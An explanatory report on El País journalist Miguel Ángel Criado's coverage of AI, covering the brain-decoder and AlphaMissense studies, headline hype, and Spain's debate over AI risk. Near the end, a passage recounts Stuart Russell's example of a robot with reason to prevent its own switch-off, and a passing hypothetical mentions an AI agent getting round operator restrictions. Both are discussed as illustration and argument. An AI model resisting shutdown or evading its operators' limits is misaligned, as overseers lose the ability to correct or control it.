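# Miguel Ángel Criado's reporting on artificial intelligence in El País

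## Who is Miguel Ángel Criado, and how much does he write about AI?

Miguel Ángel Criado is a science journalist at El País, one of Spain's main daily newspapers. He writes for Materia, the paper's science section, mostly about new research on animals, climate, archaeology, genetics and, occasionally, artificial intelligence. Of twenty-four articles under his name from 2023 and 2026, two are about AI.

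Criado is a reporter more than a commentator. The findings and warnings in his articles normally come from the scientists whose work he describes, so readers should not take them as his opinions.

### Materia

Materia began outside El País, after the daily Público closed its print edition in February 2012 and nearly 126 people lost their jobs. *How a Spanish website fills a void in science and tech news* (Fernandez, 2018), whose text dates from early 2013, describes how reporters who had covered science at Público decided to carry on without the paper. Patricia Fernández de Lis, a former editor-in-chief at Público, became the new site's director. It opened on 3 July 2012, and the Spanish sceptics' website escepticos.es welcomed it that day as the work of Público's old science desk.

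By early 2013, seven people worked in its Madrid newsroom. The site had 185,000 users a month, 70% of them in Spain and 30% in Latin America. Fernandez names only the director, so it is unclear from her article whether Criado was one of the seven.

The founders required Materia's articles to be specialised, thoroughly sourced and clear to a general reader. They ruled out making the site a collection of freelance stories with no editors behind them or a catalogue of gadgets and product launches. Fernández de Lis complained to Fernandez that much science and technology news was really "commercial information disguised as innovation", giving the launch of a new phone as an example. Materia planned to fund itself partly through advertising but refused adverts for horoscopes, fad diets and polluting companies.

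The rule about launches matters a lot for AI coverage because so much AI news consists of companies announcing new models. A newsroom that follows the rule will cover AI mainly through research papers. Materia may not still apply the rule in its 2013 form, but both of Criado's AI articles in the sample report research, although a company did the research in one of them.

Materia also published its articles under a Creative Commons licence, which let any outlet reprint them in full for free if it credited the source. More than 200 publications did so, including El Comercio in Peru and El Observador in Uruguay. Fernández de Lis chose this approach because she wanted science news to reach as many people as possible, and because links from other sites raised Materia's ranking in Google's results. Through these reprints, Materia had a Latin American readership from early on, well beyond the people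 who visited the site directly.

Materia later became part of El País. ESMH's *Scientist*, a European Science-Media Hub profile of Fernández de Lis, describes her as chief editor of Materia, "El País' science section".

### From a journal paper to an article

Most of Criado's articles start from a scientific paper. Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* send papers to registered reporters some days before publication, under an embargo that forbids anyone to run the story before a set hour. The arrangement gives reporters time to read the paper, interview its authors and find a scientist who had no part in the work, but it also means that newspapers worldwide tend to publish the same story at the same time.

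The dates of his articles fit this routine. *Science* published a study of sudden droughts on 13 April 2023 and one on the sleep of elephant seals on 20 April, and *Nature* published one on the recovery of ancient DNA from a pendant on 3 May. Criado's article on each study is dated the same day, so he almost certainly saw the papers beforehand.

Interviews with the authors supply what a paper usually leaves out, such as why they tried the experiment and what they think it is good for. But authors have an interest in their result looking important, so journalists also ask outside scientists, who can point to a small sample, an earlier study that found the opposite, or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Some organisations collect such comments and pass them to journalists. One example is Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction to an interface capable of reconstructing long sentences from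 brain images*, about a study that Criado also covered.

The final elements are the headline and the standfirst, the one or two sentences beneath it that sum up the article. The headline of his May 2023 piece on bees says that electromagnetic fields from high-voltage pylons stress the insects. The standfirst adds that insects pollinate worse near the pylons as a result, and that the evidence comes from both field experiments and laboratory tests. At most newspapers, editors write or change headlines, so this wording may not be the reporter's own.

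Some of his articles don't depend on a new paper. In 2023, for example, he reported on the Nobel Prize in Medicine and interviewed the geographer Emilio Chuvieco about forest fires.

### The range of his subjects

The best list of Criado's work from 2023 is in an archive kept by the CILAC Forum, a Latin American science forum linked to UNESCO's office in Montevideo. One page lists the ten articles he published between 3 April and 12 May, and another lists the ten he published between 26 August and 4 October.

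For 2026 there is a feed at the University of Murcia (UMU) that collects science headlines from El País and other outlets, with the names of the writers. Four of his articles turn up there:

- In March, UMU's *IA* listed his report on the Komsomolets, a Soviet nuclear submarine that has leaked radiation since it sank in 1989.
- Also in March, UMU listed an article on the genetic analysis of people buried in a Muslim cemetery in Ibiza.
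- In April, UMU listed one on what satellites can learn about societies from their lights at night.
- In June, UMU's *MICIU* listed one on how the 2011 earthquake shifted Japan six millimetres to the east.

The table counts each article once, under its main subject.

| Subject | April–May 2023 | August–October 2023 | March–June 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, plants and ecosystems | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
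| Archaeology and ancient DNA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Climate, fire and pollution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Genetics, medicine and the brain | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Earthquakes and seismology | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Human societies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **10** | **10** | **4** | **24** |

Some of these articles could be classified differently. The one on night-time light is as much about wealth and crisis as about pollution, and both AI articles would fit under genetics, medicine and the brain. But AI is not a large part of the total under any reasonable classification. Animals are his most frequent subject by a clear margin. Within six weeks, he covered emperor penguins, Przewalski's horses and endangered amphibians.

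The 2023 figure, two articles in twenty, is more reliable than the 2026 one, but it covers only about an eighth of the sixteen-page archive, whose newest article by Criado is from October 2023. The 2026 figure is almost useless as a sign of change, because even if one in ten of his articles were still about AI, a random four would include none about two times in three. The feed may also miss some of his AI coverage. Three of its pages list a total of fifteen El País science items, by Criado and others, and none is about AI. El País also has a technology section, and a feed of science headlines might not include articles he wrote for it.

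### The articles on AI

The two AI articles, with their titles as CILAC gives them in English, are:

- **1 May 2023:** "A decoder reads the thoughts recorded by a brain scanner". Subject: a system that uses AI to recover the meaning of sentences from brain scans.
- **19 September 2023:** "Google identifies millions of mutations in proteins capable of generating diseases". Subject: the use of AI from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to classify genetic variations.

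The list is almost certainly incomplete. It is based on the two archive pages and the four headlines from 2026, and includes nothing from 2024 or 2025, when AI became a daily news subject.

In both articles, AI is a tool for studying something else, the brain in one and the genome in the other. It is natural for a science reporter to encounter AI this way, for example when covering a neuroscience paper whose method involves a language model. The decoder study used one, and Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* also described the decoder.

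A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts it to make its predictions more accurate. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are built on these models.

Two other bylines are easy to confuse with his in coverage of AI. One belongs to Juan Ignacio Criado, a professor of political science at the Autonomous University of Madrid, who takes part as an academic in *¿Qué tipo de cíborgs queremos ser?*, a conversation with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh about the ethics of AI.

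The CILAC archive also holds articles by Criado's colleague González Pascual (2023), including an interview of 22 April 2023 with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO about how to regulate AI. That same week, Criado was writing about elephant seals and a newly found brain network. One week is little evidence of how El País divides its work, but it shows that a reader who wanted the paper's coverage of AI policy that spring had to look beyond Criado's articles.

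## What has he reported about what AI can do, where it fails and how it affects people?

The brain decoder and the mutation classifier in Criado's two known AI articles both make many errors, and the decoder has raised fears about the privacy of thoughts.

It is unconfirmed whether he also covered the study of language models' reliability that the Polytechnic University of Valencia (UPV) announced in September 2024, the experiments on false tweets written by GPT-3 and on GPT-4's debating skill, or the two voter studies described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*.

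### The brain decoder

On 1 May 2023, *Nature Neuroscience* published a paper by Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth of the University of Texas at Austin, and Criado's article appeared the same day. The four researchers had posted an early version online in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Yirka (2022) reported on it that month in *Decoder uses fMRI brain scans to reconstruct human thoughts*. The decoder's language model was the first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018.

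The decoder uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in the brain and needs no surgery. Earlier non-invasive decoders could identify only words or short phrases, as Science Media Centre Spain pointed out. The Texas team's advance was to reconstruct continuous language. BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind* wrongly presented the decoder as the first such machine to work without implants, and Yirka made much the same mistake.

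Blood flow makes this hard because it is slow. After a burst of brain activity, the signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. English speakers say more than two words a second, so a single brain image can reflect over 20 words at once. No method can simply read them off one by one, so the Texas team had its system guess what the person heard and check each guess against the scan:

1. **Recording.** Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner, over many sessions.
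2. **Learning one person's responses.** GPT converted the words of the stories into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. For each volunteer, the researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts, from those numbers, the activity at thousands of points in the brain. They call this an encoding model.
3. **Proposing words.** The volunteer heard a new story. A separate model estimated from the scan when new words had occurred, and GPT suggested likely continuations of the text so far.
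4. **Checking.** For every candidate text, the encoding model predicted the brain activity that it should have caused. The system kept the candidates whose predictions best fitted the real recording, and went back to step 3.

In terms of probability, the system looks for the words that maximise

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The encoding model supplies the first term on the right, which measures how well the words explain the scan. GPT supplies the second, which measures how plausible the words are as English. GPT makes the text fluent whether or not it is correct, so fluency is not evidence that the decoder works. The researchers therefore had to compare the decoder's output with text that GPT produced without any brain data.

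### How accurate was it?

The decoder was barely better than that baseline at reproducing the exact words. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of words one must replace, delete or insert to recover the original, divided by the original's length. The rate was between 92% and 94% for the three volunteers, against 96% for text made without brain data.

The results for meaning were much better. When a volunteer heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Almost every word is wrong, but the subject is right and the sense is close. Using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, Tang and colleagues found that the output was closer to the story than chance would predict at 72% to 82% of the points in it. People who read the decoded text of a story without having heard the original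 could answer nine of 16 comprehension questions.

"Better than chance" is a low standard, because a decoder could meet it at most points in a story and still get a name, a negation or the person doing the action wrong. The Texas decoder often confused "I" with "she", as in the driving example. Such errors would be serious for someone who relied on it to speak.

The subheading of Criado's article, which says that the decoder captures the meaning of sentences more than their literal wording, accurately summarizes the main result. Scientific American likewise described the output as the gist of a story. The El País headline's claim that the decoder "reads the thoughts" of a person is harder to assess, because the volunteers in the main experiment were listening to somebody else's words.

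The team went further in two smaller tests, in which volunteers silently told themselves one-minute stories and watched short films without sound. In both tests, the decoder produced text that matched the content better than chance. In Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*, Huth argued that these experiments show the decoder reading out "the thoughts, like the idea", rather than just speech. This seems fair for ideas that a person holds in mind on purpose. But the volunteers told a prepared story deliberately and at a steady pace, so the experiment didn't test whether a scanner could pick up a stray worry or a memory that someone would rather keep private.

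The sample was also very small, with only three people, one of them Huth himself. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the researchers collected a large amount of data from each volunteer and showed the effect separately in each one, a common design in this kind of neuroscience. But they could not learn from three healthy, motivated people how often the method would work in the general population or in patients with brain damage.

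### Can it read someone's mind against their will?

Not in 2023. The team tested this in two ways.

First, the researchers tried to decode one person's scans with a model trained on other people. The results were barely above chance, so before anyone could use the decoder on a particular person, that person would have had to spend many hours paying attention in a scanner.

Second, they asked trained volunteers to resist the decoding. While a story played, the volunteers counted by sevens, named animals in their heads or silently told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story disrupted the decoding especially well. In a related test, the volunteers heard two stories at once and attended to one, and the decoder mostly recovered that one.

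These results come from one decoder, and its weaknesses protected the volunteers. A better decoder might need less training or separate the counting from the story. Huth was uneasy despite the results, and Scientific American quotes him recalling his reaction: "Oh my god. We can look inside my brain."

The same article also describes a hope to set against this worry, that of restoring communication to people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. David Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen, a bioethicist at the University of Granada, began his comments on the study with a more everyday attraction. He wrote that everyone has lost a good idea because they had no pen, and that some musicians would kill to write down the melodies they dream.

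Neither use was close in 2023, because an fMRI scanner fills a room and the person inside has to keep still. The team suggested that portable devices that measure blood flow with light might eventually do the same job, but these give a coarser picture of the brain.

### Brain decoding since 2023

Later work has weakened one of the two protections. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Tang and Huth adapted a decoder trained on some people to a new person, with about an hour of scanning instead of 16. The new person could watch silent films instead of listening to language, which could help patients who have trouble understanding speech. With so little scanning needed, training time is no longer much of a barrier to misuse, although the new person still has to lie in the scanner and pay attention for that hour.

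Larger language models predict brain activity modestly better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that predictions improved by about 15% when they went from a model with 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to one with 30 billion. The 2023 decoder used the 2018 GPT, which is tiny by current standards, so it would probably do better with a newer model, though the slowness of blood flow would still limit it.

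Other groups have used a different type of scanner. In February 2025, researchers at Meta and the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language published results from 35 volunteers who typed Spanish sentences while a machine recorded their brains' magnetic fields, which change within milliseconds. The system got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best volunteers. This is far more precise than the Texas decoder, but the task was easier in an important respect because the volunteers were moving their fingers and the system could use the brain's motor signals.

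Tomoyasu Horikawa, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, extended the approach from stories to images. In a study published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, he used fMRI scans of six people watching or remembering video clips to generate written descriptions of the clips. For clips they were watching, the descriptions were accurate enough to identify the right clip among 100 about half the time.

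The most troubling result for privacy comes from brain implants. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Cell*, used electrodes in the brains of four people with severe paralysis to decode sentences the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct. They could also detect some unprompted inner speech, such as numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen. To guard against this, the researchers added a mental password that kept the decoder off until the user thought of an unusual phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

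The 2023 system needed the person's cooperation to decode. In practice, this is still true of scanners, because a scan isn't useful if the person moves about or refuses to pay attention. But with implants, whether decoding needs cooperation now depends partly on how engineers design the device.

### DeepMind's catalogue of mutations

Criado's other known AI article, published on 19 September 2023, reports on a study that appeared in *Science* that day. Jun Cheng, Žiga Avsec and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaMissense, a system that estimates whether a small change in a protein is likely to cause disease.

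Proteins are chains of amino acids, and genes hold the instructions for building them. A missense mutation is a one-letter change in a gene that swaps one amino acid for another. Sickle-cell disease comes from a single such swap, but most do no harm, and an average person carries about 9,000 of them. When doctors sequence a patient's genome, they often find a rare mutation and don't know whether it matters. Researchers have seen more than four million different missense mutations in people, and experts had classified only about 2% as harmful or harmless.

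AlphaMissense is an adaptation of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The researchers trained it on evolutionary and population data rather than on the experts' classifications, which are few and carry the experts' biases. They labeled mutations that are common in humans or other primates as harmless, since natural selection tends to remove harmful ones. They labeled mutations that nobody had observed as harmful. Many of these second labels are wrong, because many mutations are unseen only by chance, but the group is large enough for a model to learn from.

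The team then scored all 71 million missense mutations that are possible in human proteins. The results were:

| Prediction | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harmful | 32% | 23 million |
| Likely harmless | 57% | 40 million |
| Uncertain | 11% | 8 million |

The researchers checked the scores against expert classifications of 18,924 mutations in ClinVar, a public database. Given one harmful and one harmless mutation at random, AlphaMissense scored the harmful one higher 94% of the time. EVE, a strong earlier system that also did not use expert labels, did so 91% of the time. AlphaMissense was a clear but not dramatic improvement on existing tools, and much of its value lay in covering nearly every human protein.

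Criado's headline is right about "millions of mutations", but "identifies" is too strong a verb. The 23 million are predictions, and for nearly all of them nobody has checked whether the mutation causes disease.

### How far can doctors trust the predictions?

DeepMind set the boundaries between its categories so that about 90% of the predictions would be correct on ClinVar. The chance that a harmful label is right depends on how common harmful mutations are in the group being tested, so it can't be assumed to be 90% for an ordinary person's genome.

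Suppose a system correctly flags 90% of harmful mutations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a database where half the mutations are harmful, 90% of its flags are correct. If only ten of 1,000 mutations are harmful, it flags nine of those and 99 harmless ones, so just 8% of its flags are correct. Most people's genomes are much more like the second case. This is why geneticists start from a patient's symptoms and family history, and use scores like these to choose between a few candidate mutations.

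The score also gives no information about which disease a mutation causes or how severe it will be. McDonald and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaMissense on CFTR, the gene behind cystic fibrosis, and found that it rated too many mutations as harmful. Its scores correlated only modestly with patients' symptoms but corresponded well to laboratory measurements of how the protein functions. This pattern makes sense because AlphaMissense was trained on protein data, without data from patients.

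DeepMind published the predictions, so outside researchers could examine them. But the researchers could not run the original model on new cases because the company withheld the model's trained parameters.

Even so, the predictions have proved useful. Bergquist and colleagues (2025) calibrated AlphaMissense for ClinGen, a consortium that helps set standards for interpreting genetic tests, and found that AlphaMissense's highest scores can count as strong evidence that a mutation is harmful. Under the usual clinical rules, a laboratory still needs another kind of evidence to make a diagnosis, such as a family in which the mutation and the disease occur together.

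Newer systems address some of the gaps. Scores from different proteins are hard to compare, which is a problem when a patient has suspicious mutations in several genes. Orenbuch and colleagues (2025) built popEVE to put the scores on one scale, and used it to find 123 genes that nobody had linked to severe developmental disorders. DeepMind moved on to the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins, which AlphaMissense does not cover. Its AlphaGenome, which *Nature* published in January 2026, takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation changes the activity of nearby genes.

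## How does he present AI risk and hype to Spanish-speaking readers?

In the articles known to be his, Criado hardly presents AI as a risk. The headline and standfirst of both AI articles are about something AI has achieved, and neither mentions a danger. The articles contain some hype, mostly in the headlines.

### Surveys and warnings

No article by Criado has been found on the open letters about AI, the warnings of leading scientists, or the survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

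He may still have written about them, because the known lists of his work don't cover most of the obvious occasions. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, dated its open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development 22 March 2023, twelve days before the earliest article on the lists. The lists also don't cover 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction, or January 2024, when the AI Impacts survey came out.

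On 1 May 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. The only article listed for Criado that day is about a brain decoder.

### The decoder headline

In that headline, a decoder "reads the thoughts recorded by a brain scanner". The standfirst narrows the claim. The system captures the meaning of sentences more than their exact words, or "literality" in the archive's English, and does so "thanks to artificial intelligence". This limit is real, but the wording makes it sound like an achievement. A reader could easily conclude that the machine goes beyond the words to what a person really means, which would be more impressive than transcribing them. The decoder's very high word error rate suggests a more modest interpretation.

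Other outlets covered the same study on the same day or soon after. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* has a headline as strong as Criado's, and its first sentence compares the scanner to Dumbledore's wand. Its standfirst, however, states that the method worked on three people, "but only if they wanted it to". In Argentina, El Cronista's *La IA ya puede leer y transcribir pensamientos* ("AI can now read and transcribe thoughts") went further than either article. Its opening paragraph describes a system that transcribes thoughts without implants but mentions none of its limits. Its quotation from Alexander Huth, about a real leap forward from single words and short phrases, comes from the University of Texas press release.

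| Outlet | Claim in the headline | Limits in the standfirst or opening |
|---|---|---|
| Criado, El País | A decoder "reads the thoughts" | Meaning more than exact words |
| Scientific American | A "glimpse into your thoughts" | Gist only; the person is listening to stories in a scanner |
| Science News | Neuroscientists "decoded people's thoughts" | Gist only; three people; they had to be willing |
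| El Cronista | AI can "read and transcribe" thoughts | None |

All four headlines contain the word "thoughts", whereas the scientific paper's title refers to reconstructing "continuous language". Criado's headline was therefore typical of the coverage. His standfirst was more careful than El Cronista's opening but less informative than the two American ones. Its most important omission was that in 2023 the machine needed the person's cooperation, because readers will probably wonder first whether it could read their thoughts without permission.

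The headline can also be defended, since independent scientists used similar language. Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen, the Granada bioethicist, asked in his comment on the study whether it wouldn't be fabulous to have machines "able to read minds and transcribe thought". But he was describing a hope that the study brought closer, whereas the headline presents this as something the decoder already does.

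Headlines can mislead even people who read the article. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that a misleading headline affected what readers remembered and inferred from a factually correct text. A caveat lower down in Criado's article would have helped, but might not have fully corrected the impression left by "reads the thoughts".

The archive holds only headlines and standfirsts, so it doesn't show whom he quoted in either AI article, whether any of those sources were Spanish or independent of the research, or how soon the body introduced a caveat.

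### How far to trust the translation

The CILAC archive's English is plainly machine-translated. Its list of articles by González Pascual dates one of them "Sea 28 2023", because *mar*, the Spanish abbreviation for March, is also the word for sea. An argument about Criado's framing shouldn't depend on subtleties of wording in these texts.

"Reads" and "identifies" are probably safe, since both have an obvious Spanish equivalent, but the standfirst of the DeepMind article is not. In the archive's version, scientists had managed to classify just 2% of the known variations "until today thanks to DeepMind's artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this credits DeepMind with the earlier 2%. It must mean that scientists had classified only 2% until that day, when DeepMind's system changed this.

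### The mutation headline

Even with its grammar corrected, the DeepMind standfirst has no caveat. The 2% figure makes the advance look larger because readers may assume the other 98% is now settled. Readers can't tell from either line that the new classifications are predictions.

The El País headline claims more than DeepMind's own publicity for AlphaMissense, which is unusual for a newspaper. Its verb, "identifies", suggests that the job is finished. The title of the *Science* paper uses the more cautious word "prediction", and DeepMind headed its announcement "A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases", which leaves work for doctors and geneticists to do.

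### Is this particular to AI?

The pattern is probably not specific to AI, since several of Criado's articles on other subjects also pair a sweeping headline with a narrower standfirst. In April 2023, the headline on one of his articles called it "universal" to explain natural phenomena through gods and witches, but the standfirst said an analysis of a hundred societies found that humans "tend to" do so. In October, another headline stated that homosexuality in mammals "has evolutionary utility", while the standfirst used the conditional, saying it "would function" as a way of reducing aggression.

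One example is available in the original Spanish. In late April 2026, UMU listed an article of his on the genetics of Europe after Rome, which is not among the twenty-four counted earlier. According to the headline, the fall of the empire shaped the European population. The evidence, according to the standfirst, is several hundred burials on Rome's northern frontier.

His environmental headlines do contain alarm, sometimes too much. An October 2023 headline about amphibians uses the word "extinction" and puts half of all species in danger, while the share in the study published in *Nature* that day was about 41%. The standfirst adds that two in three species could disappear "if we continue at this rate".

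Criado works from research papers, which may be why he has written about the extinction of amphibians and not about the risk of human extinction from AI. His amphibian article drew on zoologists' assessments of some 8,000 individual species. Estimates of the risk from AI rest on arguments and expert judgement, and seldom include the kind of new measurement that prompts a Materia article. This is a guess, and he may have left the subject to colleagues.

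The evidence for any pattern in his AI coverage is two articles from 2023. The standfirst qualifies the headline in one but not in the other, and editors may have written both headlines and both standfirsts.

### Studies of the Spanish press

Alicia de Lara (2022) found other faults in Spanish coverage of AI. In *Retos de la divulgación de la inteligencia artificial en los cibermedios españoles*, she concluded that articles in Spain's online media lacked plain language, links to daily life and depth. The journal *Contratexto* received her study in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT launched, so it describes a time when AI was still a specialist subject.

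Judging by their headlines and standfirsts, Criado's two articles do fairly well on de Lara's first two points. They contain almost no jargon, and they are about thoughts and diseases, which everybody has. But the simple wording also introduces exaggeration. "Reads the thoughts" is much easier to understand than "reconstructs continuous language from non-invasive recordings", but less accurate. A journalist who followed de Lara's advice carelessly could produce more hype.

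*Inteligencia artificial en el debate público* examines how Spanish digital media discussed AI's risks in the year after ChatGPT's launch, when both of Criado's articles appeared. It divides the people who spoke about those risks into amplifiers and mitigators. Its main concern is that some technology executives may have promoted long-term existential risks in their own interest, drawing attention away from immediate harms and hindering regulation. It also warns that portraying AI as an abstract, uncontrollable force obscures the humans responsible for it. On the other side, it finds people who play down the risks and try to discredit those who raise them.

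An analysis of media discourse can show who raised which risk, but it is weaker evidence of why. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license powerful AI systems, but the following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Both facts are consistent with OpenAI wanting regulation on its own terms, but they don't show whether Altman believed his warnings.

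Criado's two headlines neither amplify nor play down risk, because they mention none. The DeepMind headline handles responsibility well, because Google is its grammatical subject.

A third study, *La prensa española frente a la inteligencia artificial* (2024), analyses the language El País uses in news and opinion pieces about ChatGPT. No article by Criado on ChatGPT is known, so the study is more relevant to his newspaper than to him.

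### The Spanish debate of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Spanish journalists were writing about the argument over AI alarm itself. In *¿Corre peligro la ciencia por culpa de la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), an El Español columnist admits to opening with an exaggerated warning in order to qualify it afterwards, and complains that everything written about AI has to announce either the greatest revolution in history or the most overwhelming risk ever known.

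Many of the Spanish experts who joined the debate thought talk of extinction was misplaced. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, by Antonio Villarreal, three prominent Spanish AI academics regard the apocalyptic talk about superintelligence and extinction as a smokescreen for real and immediate problems. They want people to call recent hacks by language models "cybercrimes", and they want the companies that develop the models to bear direct legal liability.

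Others say the danger comes from people, without accusing anyone of a smokescreen. Cristian Canton leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to work at Meta. He told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. López Blanco (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial*, an essay for the magazine *Letras Libres*, blames the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI rather than any supposed will of the machines. He concludes that regulation should target people, not algorithms.

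In *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, Carme Artigas (2026), Spain's secretary of state for AI until the end of 2023, was harsher on the industry but less dismissive of the risks. Her title, an idiom for being naive, is ironic. She argues that AI companies have known about the risks of their products for years and spent those years avoiding supervision. This is hard to square with the smokescreen theory, because if companies knew of serious risks and avoided oversight, their warnings may be late and self-serving but still true.

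People who take extinction risk seriously have answers to these objections that don't depend on machines having a will. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. On this view, a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous even if it had no feelings or wishes. López Blanco could reply, correctly, that a person chose the goal. The real disagreement is over whether people could still correct the mistake afterwards.

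The warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Hinton quit his job at Google before making his. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5%. The median was 10% for a differently worded question about humans failing to control advanced AI. These estimates are not firm, since the median doubled with the wording, and worried researchers may be over-represented because only about 15% of those invited took part. Even so, the survey makes it hard to treat the concern as a marketing invention.

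In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and then measured their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. This is good evidence that talk of extinction does not distract the public from present harms. It is weaker evidence about legislators and newsrooms, which have limited time and may well drop one subject to deal with another.

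None of Criado's known articles takes a side in this dispute.

### Should journalists stop describing AI as if it were human?

In November, SMC España's *El artículo que ChatGPT no quiere que leas* (2026) advised against describing AI in human terms. It cites news reports of models that "hallucinate", "cheat" and "rebel", and even of "civilisations" of AI agents that "sacrifice" themselves. SMC España accepts that science writers have always used such metaphors, calling genes "selfish" or saying that a virus "isn't interested" in killing its host. But it considers chatbots a special case because their makers designed them to seem intelligent, conscious and friendly, so readers are more likely to take the metaphor literally.

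Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the Spanish research council's AI institute, adds a commercial reason. He told journalists at a briefing that describing the models in human terms makes them look extraordinarily advanced and powerful to investors, customers and the public. SMC España also quotes the American writer Leif Weatherby, who blames the current panic about runaway AI on a misleading way of thinking that began in AI research and spread to headlines and policy.

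The advice is hard to apply. SMC España's own title, "The article ChatGPT doesn't want you to read", attributes a wish to the chatbot, evidently as a joke. Agencia SINC describes language models as "committing" hacks in the same standfirst that reports the academics' demand that companies take responsibility. Neutral wording can also mislead. If an AI agent gets round a restriction that its operators set, "disobeyed" may give a reader a better idea of what to expect next time than "produced an unintended output".

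Criado's headlines show that hype doesn't depend on human verbs. "Reads" is a fairly harmless word for a machine, since supermarket scanners read barcodes, and the problem with the decoder headline is the word "thoughts". The DeepMind headline credits a company rather than a machine with a mind, as SMC España would presumably prefer, but it still presents predictions as discoveries.
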